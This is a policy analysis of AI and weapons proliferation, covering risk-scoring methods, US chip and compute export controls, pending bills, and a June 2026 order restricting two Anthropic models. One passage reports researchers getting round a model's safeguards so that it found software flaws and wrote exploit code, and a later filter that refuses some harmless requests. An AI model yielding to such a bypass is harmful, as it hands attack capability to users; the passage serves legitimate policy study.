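*Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker, 2024) argues that attention to hypothetical CBRN weapons has diverted policymakers from military uses of AI that already endanger civilians. These uses are intelligence, surveillance, target acquisition and reconnaissance (ISTAR).

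They link targeting to personal data. Companies train general-purpose models partly on information about ordinary people, and attackers can sometimes extract training data from a finished model by studying its answers. A foreign military could use such information to identify and track people. They say limits on computing power or the release of weights would not prevent this, so policymakers should consider removing personal data from commercial models and keeping military systems separate from those models.

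Khlaaf and colleagues' main examples are Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy, AI systems that Israel has used to select or track targets in Gaza. They say the systems' unreliable use of personal data contributed to a large civilian death toll. They also cite companies that have offered general-purpose models to the American military, including for reports on possible targets.

The examples are strong evidence that AI targeting is a present concern. They are much weaker evidence that commercial models spread the ability to do it, because, as Khlaaf and colleagues acknowledge, none of the three Israeli systems is a general-purpose commercial model. An army with its own surveillance network also has better data than it could extract from a chatbot. Removing personal data from commercial models might protect people's privacy, but it would probably do little to stop such an army from using AI for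 targeting.

One reply is that a single nuclear or biological attack could kill so many people that even a small increase in its likelihood deserves serious attention. The risk is also less hypothetical than it was in 2024, now that a developer has reported significant uplift to well-resourced actors. It remains partly hypothetical because no public case shows a state using a frontier model to build a nuclear or biological weapon.

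Bajema and Zarka share the concern about narrow attention but call for a better balance among biological, nuclear and chemical risks. They worry that the focus on AI and biology may hide equally serious nuclear and chemical risks, including the use of AI in early warning and targeting by nuclear-armed states. Errors in either use could escalate a crisis even if no one had built a new weapon. They still consider the connection between AI and biology "undeniably important".

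Gupta and Reddie would widen the scope to any AI system that people intentionally use, or could immediately use, to cause physical, digital or psychological harm or to gain an asymmetric advantage in conflict. They also include systems that "materially facilitate" such effects. This definition would cover targeting and surveillance, but it could also cover translation or logistics software in almost any army, so officials would need a further test to decide what to restrict.

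Conventional targeting is also harder to treat as proliferation, because most states may lawfully have conventional weapons and many governments want AI for them. But the US Treasury already includes drone procurement in its assessment of proliferation financing, which is an official precedent for counting some conventional arms. An assessment can include both kinds of weapon if it reports them separately. The same model might help a state's nuclear programme a little and its targeting a lot, and an average would misrepresent both.

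## Combining threat, vulnerability and consequence into a score

To decide which route matters most, an assessor needs a rule for combining the judgments of each route's threat, vulnerability and consequence. Different rules can produce different rankings of the same routes.

### Four methods and who uses them

In a *written summary judgment*, officials weigh the evidence and state a conclusion in words. The U.S. Treasury's 2026 assessment, for example, says the United States faces a "higher risk" because of the size of its economy, the dollar's prominence and its dual-use industries, but attaches no number. HM Treasury used a similar method for Britain's 2021 assessment. Its staff gathered evidence, judged each part and considered mitigations, and other departments then reviewed the results. The assessment's chapter on method defines the terms in words and contains no scale.

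A *risk matrix* is a grid whose rows usually show how likely an event is and whose columns show how severe it would be. Each cell gives a rating such as low, medium or high. A financial firm using RUSI's *Institutional Proliferation Finance Risk Assessment Guide* also judges the likelihood and impact of each risk, and then how well its controls work.

Governments often publish ratings too. Of the 23 national assessments in RUSI's 2024 brief, 16 rate the country's risk, and 11 of those ratings are low or medium-low. Thailand rates consequences on a five-level scale from "negligible" to "catastrophic", and RUSI's 2019 guide for governments has a table of consequence ratings. Arnold and Salisbury's 2024 update of that guide suggests no new methods. A published rating does not show how officials reached it. They may have used a matrix or simply agreed on a word.

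Officials can also give each part a score, say from 1 to 5, and multiply the three scores. These scores are *ordinal*, which means they only put things in order. A 4 is worse than a 2, but not necessarily twice as bad.

The US Department of Homeland Security defined risk as the product of threat, vulnerability and consequence in its 2009 guidance on security grants. In its *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010), the National Research Council doubted that the department multiplied them in practice, because some grant programmes gave threat a weight of 0.20 or 0.10. Such a weight multiplies every product by the same constant, which leaves the ranking unchanged. It would matter only if officials added the parts or worked with logarithms.

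An *expected-loss calculation* uses probabilities and a measured loss instead of scores:

R = P(attempt) × P(success given attempt) × loss

For AI routes, the loss to other governments is whatever the weapons programme gains, which an assessor can measure in months. *Risk Analysis for Critical Asset Protection* (McGill, Ayyub and Kaminskiy, 2007) proposes a quantitative framework for infrastructure that estimates consequences, vulnerability and the likelihood of attack, then compares the benefits and costs of protection. Neither the American nor the British proliferation financing assessment contains such a calculation.

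### Two routes in opposite orders

The figures in this example are invented. Route X is middling in every respect. A state will very probably try route Y and probably fail, but it gains two years if it succeeds.

| | Route X: score | Route X: estimate | Route Y: score | Route Y: estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | 3 | 50% chance of an attempt | 5 | 90% chance of an attempt |
| Vulnerability | 3 | 50% chance of success if tried | 1 | 5% chance of success if tried |
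| Consequence | 3 | 3 months gained | 5 | 24 months gained |
| Combined | 27 | 0.75 months expected | 25 | 1.08 months expected |

Route X is the greater risk when the routes are ranked by the product of their scores, but route Y comes first when they are ranked by expected gain, which is 0.5 × 0.5 × 3 = 0.75 months for X and 0.9 × 0.05 × 24 = 1.08 months for Y.

The two methods disagree because the scores compress large differences into a short scale. Route X is ten times as likely as Route Y to succeed if tried, but its vulnerability score is only three times as high. Route Y yields eight times the gain of Route X, but its consequence score is less than twice as high. The scores understate the difference in consequence more than the difference in vulnerability, which puts Y at a disadvantage.

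The numbering is also arbitrary, and changing it changes the scores even though the routes stay the same. If the assessor numbered the same five levels from 0 to 4, route X would score 8 and route Y would score 0. If each level counted double the one below it (1, 2, 4, 8, 16), X would score 64 and Y would score 256.

Expected gain also has a weakness, because neither route would produce its expected figure. Route X yields three months or nothing, and route Y yields two years or nothing. A government might consider a two-year gain far more than eight times as bad as a three-month one, for example if two years were enough to finish a first weapon. It would then worry more about Y even if the expected gains were equal. The National Research Council similarly warns that a single estimate of consequences can mislead when the decision maker's concern does not rise in proportion to the loss.

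### What a matrix hides

A matrix avoids multiplying scores but has related faults. The example below, also invented, combines the gain to the programme from a route with the chance that the route is tried and succeeds.

| Chance of a successful attempt | Gain under 1 month | Gain of 1 to 12 months | Gain over 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 50% | Medium | High | High |
| 10% to 50% | Low | Medium | High |
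| Under 10% | Low | Low | Medium |

Route X has a 25% chance of yielding three months, and route Y has a 4.5% chance of yielding 24 months. The matrix rates both as medium, so it cannot rank them.

In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the American risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox analysed such grids mathematically and found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps less than 10%. He calls one cause *range compression*, where very different risks get the same rating. In the matrix above, a 12% chance of gaining two months and a 48% chance of gaining ten are both rated medium, although the second has 20 times the expected gain.

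A matrix can also rank risks in the wrong order. A 9% chance of gaining 11 months has an expected gain of about one month but rates low. A 12% chance of gaining two months has an expected gain of only about a quarter of a month, yet rates medium. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats an example from Cox's work in which a matrix based on an American military standard reverses the order of two fuel-leak hazards.

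Cox found that such errors are worst when likelihood and severity are negatively correlated, meaning that likelier events tend to do less harm. A matrix can then be "worse than useless", leading to worse decisions than random choice. AI routes may well follow this pattern, because open-weight models are easier to get than the best closed models but usually somewhat less capable, and so less useful.

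Cox also objects that two assessors can give opposite ratings to the same risk, because they have to interpret vague categories for themselves. He adds that ratings are a poor guide to spending, since officials cannot tell from a rating of "high" how much a control would reduce the risk or what it would cost. He advises people to use matrices cautiously and explain the judgments built into them, but he does not reject them altogether.

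### When routes and judgments depend on each other

Officials may want to know how likely it is that at least one route succeeds. The probability that route X is tried and succeeds is 25%, and for route Y it is 4.5%. If the routes are independent, the chance that neither succeeds is 0.75 × 0.955, or about 72%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 28%.

Real routes are seldom independent. If two routes use the same supplier, one arrest can stop both. The same planners may also choose between routes, and a programme that has already succeeded by one may never try the other.

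With these two routes, the error is small, because the answer must be between 25% and 29.5% as long as each route keeps its own chance of success. The error can be much larger with more routes. Ten independent routes with a 10% chance each give a 65% chance of at least one success, but if all ten depend on one broker and succeed or fail together, the chance is only 10%.

Gains from several routes cannot simply be added together. *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"* (Cox, 2008) calls this problem nonadditivity. For example, three independent routes might each offer a 50% chance of obtaining the same model, which would save a programme ten months. Adding the expected gains gives 15 months, more than the model could save. The correct figure is 8.75 months, because a second copy adds nothing and the chance that at least one route succeeds is 87.5%.

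Cox also criticises the formula for ignoring correlations between its parts. Suppose the state considering route X is equally likely to be skilled or unskilled. A skilled state has a 90% chance of trying the route and a 90% chance of succeeding if it tries, while both figures are 10% for an unskilled state. Both still average 50%, as in the table. But the chance of a successful attempt is the average of 81% and 1%, which is 41%, rather than the 25% obtained by multiplying the two averages. The expected gain rises to 1.23 months, and route X now ranks above route Y.

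The formula already allows for this, because its second term is the chance of success *given an attempt*. Here that is 82%, since most attempts come from skilled states. But the mistake is easy to make, especially if intelligence officers judge the threat and security engineers separately judge the vulnerability.

### An adversary that chooses after seeing the defences

The most serious objection to fixed probabilities is that a weapons programme can look at the defences before it chooses a route. The National Research Council contrasts terrorists with storms, which strike at random however strong a building is. Terrorists prefer soft targets, so a change in vulnerability also changes the threat.

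Rasmussen made this point about nuclear risk in 1976, in a warning quoted by the National Research Council. WASH-1400, a study of reactor accidents, had assumed that failures were basically random. Rasmussen thought this assumption was clearly wrong for deliberate acts such as "imagined diversion scenarios".

*How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) describes how an attacker who learns the experts' risk ranking can make it wrong. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. The attacker avoids the top two because the defenders may be ready for them and the bottom two because they may be too hard, so he chooses the middle one. The attacks the experts considered most likely then have no chance of happening. A different attacker might choose whatever the experts thought most likely to succeed, which would make their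 ranking correct even if they had drawn it up at random.

Keeping the ranking secret does not solve the problem. In Brown and Cox's main example, an attacker chooses between attack A, with a 30% chance of success, and attack B, with a 60% chance. A successful attack on an undefended target kills a million people. The defender can guard one target heavily, cutting deaths there to 100,000, or guard both lightly, cutting deaths at either to 200,000.

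The best defence depends on what the attacker can find out before acting. The attack probabilities in this table come from Brown and Cox, and the expected deaths follow from their figures.

| What the attacker can learn first | Chance of attack A | Chance of attack B | Expected deaths if the defender guards only B | Expected deaths if the defender guards both lightly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing decisive | 0% | 100% | 60,000 | 120,000 |
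| Whether B would work | 40% | 60% | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each would work | 30% | 42% | 342,000 | 144,000 |

A defender who considers only the starting probabilities will expect attack B and guard only its target. This is right only in the first row. In the second row, the attacker switches to A after learning that B would fail, and in the last row, switches whenever A would work.

Brown and Cox call such a collection of possible probabilities an *uncertainty set*. They suggest choosing the defence whose worst expected loss across the set is smallest. Here that means guarding both targets lightly, because the worst expected loss is then 144,000 deaths rather than 342,000.

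A weapons institute can also do research before committing to a route. It may learn from an early purchase how carefully a seller checks customers, or read in court records how investigators caught someone else. The 90% chance that the institute attempts route Y could therefore fall sharply if the institute learned that Y was well guarded.

Cox recommends *two-level models* instead of the formula. The defender works out the adversary's best response to each possible set of defences, then chooses the set for which that response does the least harm. A simple version of this is to compare diverted chips with the programme's best remaining route, rather than with no AI at all.

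These models are limited too, because they assume that the defender knows what the adversary wants and can do, and that the adversary chooses well. In practice, a procurement office may keep using a familiar broker long after a better route appears. If the programme learns little before it acts, as in the first row of the table, the ordinary calculation gives the right answer.

Ezell and colleagues, whom Brown and Cox were answering, had defended expected consequences as "a useful first-order indicator of terrorism risk". They argued that every probability, whether of an earthquake or a terrorist attack, depends on what the assessor currently knows. This is a reasonable defence of using the calculation for a first look at which routes are dangerous, but a much weaker one of using the results to place controls, because adversaries respond to controls.

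### The review of homeland security models

The National Research Council reviewed six of the DHS's models and methods at the request of Congress. It found that the models for natural disasters were near the state of the art, that they drew on extensive data, and that analysts had checked their results against events. It found no other DHS risk analysis yet adequate for supporting decisions, because nobody had tested whether the results were valid and reliable.

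The committee accepted that risk is a function of threat, vulnerability and consequence, but considered the product of the three "not an adequate calculation tool" for terrorism. It wanted the department to stop writing the formula with multiplication signs. The US Treasury's definition of proliferation financing risk, which uses the terms "function" and "summary judgment", is consistent with that advice.

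The National Research Council also objected to false precision. In a demonstration with made-up data for downtown Chicago, DHS analysts added protective measures that raised an index from 52.48 to 68.78, and called this a "31.06 percent decrease in vulnerability". The committee could not tell what had fallen by 31.06%. It also noted that if the index were accurate only to within 20%, the true figures could be 63 before the measures and 55 after, which would reverse the result.

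The ranking of routes X and Y fails the same test. If X's expected gain is 20% higher than estimated and Y's is 20% lower, the gains are 0.90 and 0.86 months, and X comes first again. Reporting Y's gain as 1.08 months would imply more precision than any assessor has.

Even with perfect data, officials might disagree about the ranking. One department may care most about nuclear weapons and another about drones. The committee cites the economist Kenneth Arrow's proof that no unique method can combine such differing priorities into one group ranking. The relative weight of a nuclear gain and a drone gain is therefore a political choice, and anyone who includes a weight in the formula is making that choice.

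The review concerns terrorism and dates from 2010, so its findings about particular models may be out of date. There are more past cases of state procurement than of nuclear or biological terrorism, which should make some probabilities easier to estimate. But states still react to defences, and a state with an intelligence service can probably learn more about those defences than a terrorist group can.

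### The case for simple scores

Scores can still help people think about risk, even if they are poor inputs for arithmetic. The National Research Council itself considered the three-part framework suitable for breaking down risk and organising information. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) likewise says risk analysis can clarify assumptions, structure complicated problems and show what further evidence would be useful.

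For example, route Y's scores of 5, 1 and 5 show that a state wants the route and would gain a lot from it, but that it is well guarded. Another team can dispute the 1 without reopening the other two judgments. A reader who sees only the combined score of 25 can't see these differences or dispute a single judgment, and would probably treat Y much like X.

A purely written judgment can make it even harder to see why a ranking changed. For example, the US Treasury reordered its main threat actors without giving separate ratings that would explain the new order.

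The most defensible approach is therefore to print the three ratings side by side, with the reasons for each, without multiplying them. The National Research Council similarly recommends comparing very different risks without forcing them onto a common scale. Separate ratings work well for sorting a long list of routes into those that need detailed study and those that do not, but close decisions, such as whether to spend the next million dollars on one option or another, need actual estimates.

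### Expert estimates and sensitivity tests

Most of those estimates have to come from people. According to the National Academies, expert opinion is often the only information available for some of the risks of nuclear war and nuclear terrorism, and the same is true of several AI routes. *Expert elicitation* is a structured way of collecting such opinions. It has several steps:

1. Ask a precise question. "Will the state try route Y?" has no useful answer until the organiser names a period, an actor and what would count as an attempt.
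2. Ask each expert separately for a low, a central and a high estimate, so that the most senior person does not set everyone else's answer.
3. Record the assumptions about intent and capability behind each number.
4. Let the experts compare their reasons and revise their answers, but keep a record of those who still disagree.
5. Check the estimates later against what happened.

The National Research Council found the DHS weak on several of these points. It described the process for judging threats as ad hoc and dependent on which experts were available. It wanted officials to document dissenting views and explain whether they came from different information or different assumptions. Such a record would have been useful for weight theft, where RAND's experts disagreed most about states. Averaging their estimates would have hidden the disagreement about states, which matters most here.

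Experts who can't agree on a number may still agree on its rough size. The National Academies list *order-of-magnitude estimates* among the methods for assessing nuclear risks. Analysts set extreme bounds on a probability and then narrow them. For route Y, everyone might accept that the chance of success lies between one in a thousand and one in two. Evidence from security tests might narrow the range to between one in a hundred and one in ten.

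Assessors then have to carry the range through the calculation. Multiplying the three lowest estimates, and then the three highest, usually gives too wide a range, because all three are unlikely to be at the same extreme unless something links them. A Monte Carlo simulation, like the one CNAS used to estimate chip smuggling, avoids this by drawing many random combinations. But assessors still have to make assumptions about how the inputs move together, and the result can be badly wrong if they treat linked inputs as independent.

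A *sensitivity test* is simpler. The assessor changes one input, holds the rest fixed and sees whether the conclusion changes. The National Research Council notes that uncertainty by a factor of three to ten, or even more, is not unusual in mature risk assessments. The next table therefore varies route Y's chance of success between about a third and three times the original 5%, with route X fixed at 0.75 months.

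| Route Y's chance of success if tried | Route Y's expected gain | Higher expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7% | 0.37 months | X |
| 3.5% | 0.76 months | About equal |
| 5% | 1.08 months | Y |
| 15% | 3.24 months | Y |

The order changes at about 3.5%. Few experts could reliably tell a 3% chance from a 5% chance for an operation nobody has seen, so the example does not establish which route is the greater risk. The other inputs for Y have more room for error. For X to rank first, the chance of an attempt would have to fall from 90% to below about 63%, or the gain from 24 months to below about 17.

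If the order of the routes matters, the assessor should therefore spend most of the remaining effort on how well route Y's defences work. The order hardly matters if the government would apply the same controls either way. As Brown and Cox point out, information that cannot change a decision has no value for that decision, even if it makes the forecast more accurate.

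## Regulation and supervision on each route

An assessor has to know which rules apply to each route, who checks that companies follow them, and what happens to a company that does not. The table sets these out as of early December 2026. It mostly covers American law, which governs most of the chips and hosted models discussed so far.

| Route | Main rule | Who checks | Penalty | Public enforcement record |
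|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Export licence | Sellers, then the Commerce Department | Prison, fines, trade restrictions | Prosecutions and guilty pleas |
| Rented computing power | Licence above a size threshold, or where the supplier knows of a weapons use | Chip suppliers and data centres, then the Commerce Department | As for chips | None known; the main rule began in November |
| Theft of closed weights | Criminal law, and security duties on developers | Depends on the law | Fines for developers | No confirmed theft to prosecute |
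| Open weights | Generally exempt | Nobody | None | None |
| Hosted models | Sanctions and the provider's own terms | Mainly the provider | Closed accounts; legal penalties under sanctions | One export order, lifted after 18 days |

The statutory penalties for breaking export controls are heavy. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows up to 20 years in prison for a wilful breach, and civil fines can reach twice the value of the transaction. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can also put a foreign company on its Entity List, which restricts the American goods that others may send it.

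### What a supplier has to know

BIS (2025) published a policy statement on 13 May 2025 that links AI training directly to weapons. The bureau had concluded that access to advanced chips for training AI models could enable WMD and military-intelligence uses in Macau and in countries under an American arms embargo. These countries, which the regulations call Country Group D:5, include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Three activities may need a licence:

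- supplying advanced chips to a company, such as a foreign cloud provider, that will use them to train models for a client headquartered in one of these places
- putting chips that a provider already has to that use
- giving support or services, as an American person or company, that may assist such training.

The licence requirement depends on the supplier's "knowledge" that the model will be used for WMD or military-intelligence purposes. Under the export regulations, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, so a supplier can have it without proof. Suppliers also may not "self-blind" by avoiding questions so that they don't learn the answers.

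Even so, the test is hard to apply to a general-purpose model. A cloud provider in Malaysia that learns its client is a missile institute clearly needs to ask for a licence. But if the client is an online retailer whose model the Chinese army might adopt two years later, the provider may know exactly who the client is and still not know of any military use. The guidance works against a weapons institute that fails to hide its identity, but much less well against transfers from a civilian developer to the military.

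All three activities also concern *training*, so they don't cover an institute that rents chips only to run a finished model. BIS has older "catch-all" controls that can require a licence for any item destined for a WMD programme, even if the item is on no control list, but these again depend on what the supplier knows.

The Entity List gives BIS more freedom. BIS can list a foreign company that trains models for a client from an embargoed country if those models *could* support these uses, even when the company has broken no rule. No penalty based specifically on the 2025 statement appears to be public.

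### From purpose to quantity

The November 2026 rule on rented computing power applies whatever the model is for. A supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that provides more computing power than the limit (about 750 H100s) to a company headquartered in Macau or any embargoed country, including China. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the limit applies to a single data centre or to several "linked" ones that share resources or workloads.

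According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the rule also covers customers who train or supply models for restricted companies, and subsidiaries whose ultimate parent is in a restricted country. A Singaporean firm could therefore trigger it by renting chips to train a model for a Chinese client. The rule does not apply to commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers.

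Chips already installed abroad can fall under the rule if their use changes. Data centres that were above the limit when the rule took effect on 19 November 2026 have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. BIS will consider applications case by case, as Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) notes, so the rule is not a ban.

Companies do most of the checking. The data centre has to find out who owns its customers, and the chip supplier has to obtain records of those checks. If the data centre won't provide the information, the supplier must resolve that warning sign before going ahead. This is an improvement on asking only for a delivery address. But the supplier earns money from the sale, and diverters have already deceived suppliers with false end users and dummy servers.

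A weapons institute can stay below the limit by only running an existing model or by spreading its demand over unrelated providers. It then faces only the older controls, which depend on someone recognising the institute.

The choice of countries leaves another gap, because the US arms-embargo group excludes Pakistan, which American intelligence counts among the main nuclear threats. A Pakistani company could rent more than the limit without triggering the new rule, although it would face other controls if it were on the Entity List or if the provider knew of a weapons use.

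BIS (2026) describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. The Treasury's role suggests that officials were concerned about AI chips even though the Treasury's 2026 assessment did not mention AI.

### Licences for the chips themselves

American rules on direct sales to China vary by chip. They bar Nvidia's Blackwell chips but allow some weaker ones, including the L20 and L2, without a licence. The H200 needs a licence. In January 2026 BIS stopped presuming that it would refuse H200 licences and began to decide case by case. According to the House Select Committee on the CCP, the conditions include volume caps, customer screening, controls on remote access and testing by an independent laboratory in the United States.

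Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s to China by late November. The company still made $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the region in the three months to October. Most Chinese buyers can lawfully buy these chips, so an assessor can't use a licensing system to find out where they ended up.

Outside China, the November rule added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to about 40 countries for which exporters already needed a licence. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt in the five new countries if the exporter reports the transactions. Katten says it must do so monthly. The exemption makes sense for large American cloud companies, but it relies on them to know who their cloud customers are.

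Official checks after delivery are weakest in China. According to a congressional letter on chipmaking equipment, quoted by the House committee, American officials need permission from the Chinese authorities for a verification visit. A visit can take weeks or months to arrange, and Chinese security staff escort the visitors. Inspectors who give that much notice may confirm that a machine exists, but they are unlikely to catch anyone misusing it.

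### The bills before Congress

The House committee's April report recommended six bills. None had become law by 4 December 2026, but three had come close.

| Bill | What it would do | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months; limit remote use | Cleared for the annual defence bill |
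| Chip Security Act | Require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad | Cleared for the defence bill |
| Match Act | Seek matching limits on chipmaking tools from allies, then apply American controls to foreign sellers | Cleared for the defence bill |
| Remote Access Security Act | Let the Commerce Department license remote access to controlled equipment | Passed by the House only |
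| Scale Act | Tie chip export limits to what China can make itself | Not among the three cleared |
| Stop Shells Act | Help to stop diversion of chipmaking tools | Not among the three cleared |

On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to attach the three bills to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the three bills will probably become law, but their wording could still change. Negotiators had already softened the Match Act, which would now require foreign companies to get American permission to service restricted tools in China. An earlier version would have banned them from doing so.

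The AI Overwatch Act has also changed. The version introduced in the House would have given Congress 30 days' notice of certain licences and a chance to block them, according to *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026). Blocking a licence would have required a joint resolution, which a president can veto, so a president who wanted a sale could usually have let it go ahead. The 18-month block that Eastland describes would be a much firmer limit.

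The Chip Security Act would do most to improve supervision, because it would let officials check chips after they leave the United States. Nvidia and other companies had called tracking untested and possibly infeasible. On 30 November, however, Nvidia said it would require some cloud customers abroad to install software that can report its processors' locations for US government audits. Tracking would still not show officials who was using the chips remotely.

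### The June 2026 order on two hosted models

The rules on chips and rented computing power do not cover someone who asks a hosted model for help. In June 2026 the Commerce Department tried to bring that route under export controls for the first time.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a few partners |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department orders Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person either model; Anthropic disables both for everyone |
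| 23 June | A customer, Legion LegalTech, sues |
| 26 June | The department exempts selected partners for Mythos 5 |
| 30 June | The department lifts the requirement for both models |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 has fewer and was meant for defensive cybersecurity work. Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards that led it to identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one.

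Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the order, which applied to foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company cut off Americans too because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

The government and Anthropic seem to have disagreed about how serious the problem was. According to press accounts cited in Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a US company had warned officials that the method unlocked the model's unrestricted hacking abilities. Anthropic says every other model it tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. If so, the order denied attackers very little. But Anthropic was defending its own product, and its *Statement on the US government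 directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the security concern, so outsiders can't properly compare the government's case with Anthropic's.

To end the dispute, Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported method in over 99% of cases, at the cost of refusing more harmless programming requests. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports the three terms in Lutnick's second letter of the case's final week, the one lifting the controls. Anthropic agreed to:

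- look for security risks and deal with them
- work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models
- report malicious activity to the government.

The department can reimpose the controls if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks these commitments. Sobhan describes no other penalty. Anthropic also promised government evaluators earlier access to its most capable models and safeguards, but this is one company's commitment, not an industry rule. The executive order President Trump signed on 2 June sets up only a voluntary scheme, under which developers may offer models to the government for up to 30 days before giving them to trusted partners.

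Concern about hacking prompted the order, and no published account connects it with a weapons programme. The order still matters for this route because it showed that the government could cut off a hosted model quickly, but only by cutting off everyone. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning or any contractual remedy. An order that disrupts so many other users is hard to use against a weapons institute that may have only a handful of accounts.

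### The legal basis for the order

The letter was an *"is informed" letter*, with which BIS privately notifies one company of a new licence requirement. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department has sent such letters fairly regularly to chip companies, usually to restrict sales to particular Chinese customers that may be involved in WMD work. This letter, by contrast, covered every foreign person in the world.

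Lutnick's first legal ground was a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. His second was a regulation on military-intelligence uses in a defined group of countries, including China and Russia. That regulation seems a poor basis for cutting off a Canadian office worker. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials some factual reason to worry about foreign military intelligence, but calls a worldwide requirement on this basis unprecedented.

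No court ruled on these arguments. Legion LegalTech, which has employees in Canada, argued in its suit that the order exceeded the department's powers. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* records that the suit ended after access returned. The government may therefore try the same approach again, with its legal position no clearer.

### Whether a model's answer can be an export

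The order treated access to a model as an export of the model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that the export regulations support this. Under them, giving controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it, but only if there is a "release". Someone who types a question into Fable 5 never sees its weights, architecture or source code. BIS said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology.

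Earlier official opinions also suggest that the department lacks general power over remote access. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS advised companies that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Companies still rely on those opinions, which remain on the bureau's website. The Remote Access Security Act would also be largely unnecessary if the department already had this power.

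The Commerce Department could respond that distillation lets users extract a model's abilities through its answers. The essay compares this with recovering a program's source code from its object code, the form that a computer runs. This is laborious but possible, yet the regulations do not treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as an export. The comparison is useful but imperfect, since large-scale distillation may have a greater practical effect.

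Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, has suggested a narrower theory that fits weapons better, in which the controlled item would be the model's answer rather than the model. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use an item. If a foreign engineer receives an unpublished method for making a controlled missile part, it arguably doesn't matter whether an American engineer or a hosted model wrote it.

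This theory avoids the problem of release, since the user receives the answer. It would still leave most answers uncontrolled. Published information is generally exempt, so a model that restates a textbook would export nothing that needs a licence. The information must also be "required" for a particular controlled item, which a general explanation of heat transfer would not be. A new and specific solution to a controlled engineering problem is the most likely to need a licence, and is also the kind of answer that would most help an experienced weapons team.

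The theory would be difficult to enforce. No employee reads an answer before it leaves the company, so the provider would need software to decide, in seconds, whether the text was controlled technology and whether the user was foreign. The June letter named the models as a whole but did not name any controlled item they might help to make, so it leaves the status of individual answers unresolved.

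The November rule on rented computing power avoids the same legal problem by attaching the licence to the chips, which are clearly goods. BIS can require a licence when a supplier sends chips to a foreign data centre, and again when the data centre changes their use. BIS cannot do the same for a model hosted in the United States, because no chip leaves the country. Mayer Brown suggests BIS could publish a temporary control based on technical features of the models. Companies would then know which models it covered, but courts might still have to decide whether access is an export.

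Treasury sanctions offer another legal basis for restricting access. They already restrict some cloud services to Russia, and companies generally may not deal with a weapons body that the Treasury has blocked. But the main sanctions law protects the exchange of "informational materials", which arguably include a model's answers. A provider also has to recognise a sanctioned customer before it can refuse service.

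No agency is specifically responsible for supervising distillation. The House committee wants the Commerce and Justice departments to treat it as industrial espionage, but acknowledges that existing law doesn't always clearly cover it. Using fraudulent accounts may break other laws, but for now the usual penalty is that the provider closes the accounts.

### Why models and data are hard to put on a control list

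The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required licences to export some closed model weights, but BIS never enforced it and formally withdrew it in November 2026. Under the catch-all controls, a developer can still need a licence to send weights to a known weapons programme.

Other countries face the same difficulty in deciding what to list. Most export-control systems would treat a model as software or technology, according to Kolja Brockmann's 2026 analysis for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Software is controlled if a list names it or if somebody "specially designed or modified" it for a controlled item. Technology is controlled if it is "required" to achieve the performance that puts an item on the list.

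These tests work quite well for specialised AI. Basic learning algorithms are too widely useful to meet them. Training data becomes easier to classify as people select and label it for one purpose, and many arms makers commission their own data sets. A model trained on test data to guide a particular missile would probably be covered.

A general frontier model, by contrast, will often fail both tests because nobody designed it for missiles, even if it is useful to missile engineers. Controls might cover it once an institute had trained it further on the institute's own weapons data, but by then the model would already be inside the programme. Brockmann accepts that controls can't cover every widely useful model without seriously disrupting AI development and trade.

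Open weights are even harder to control. Publicly available software is generally exempt, so a weapons institute can download a model without any authority having to approve the download or any company having to record it.

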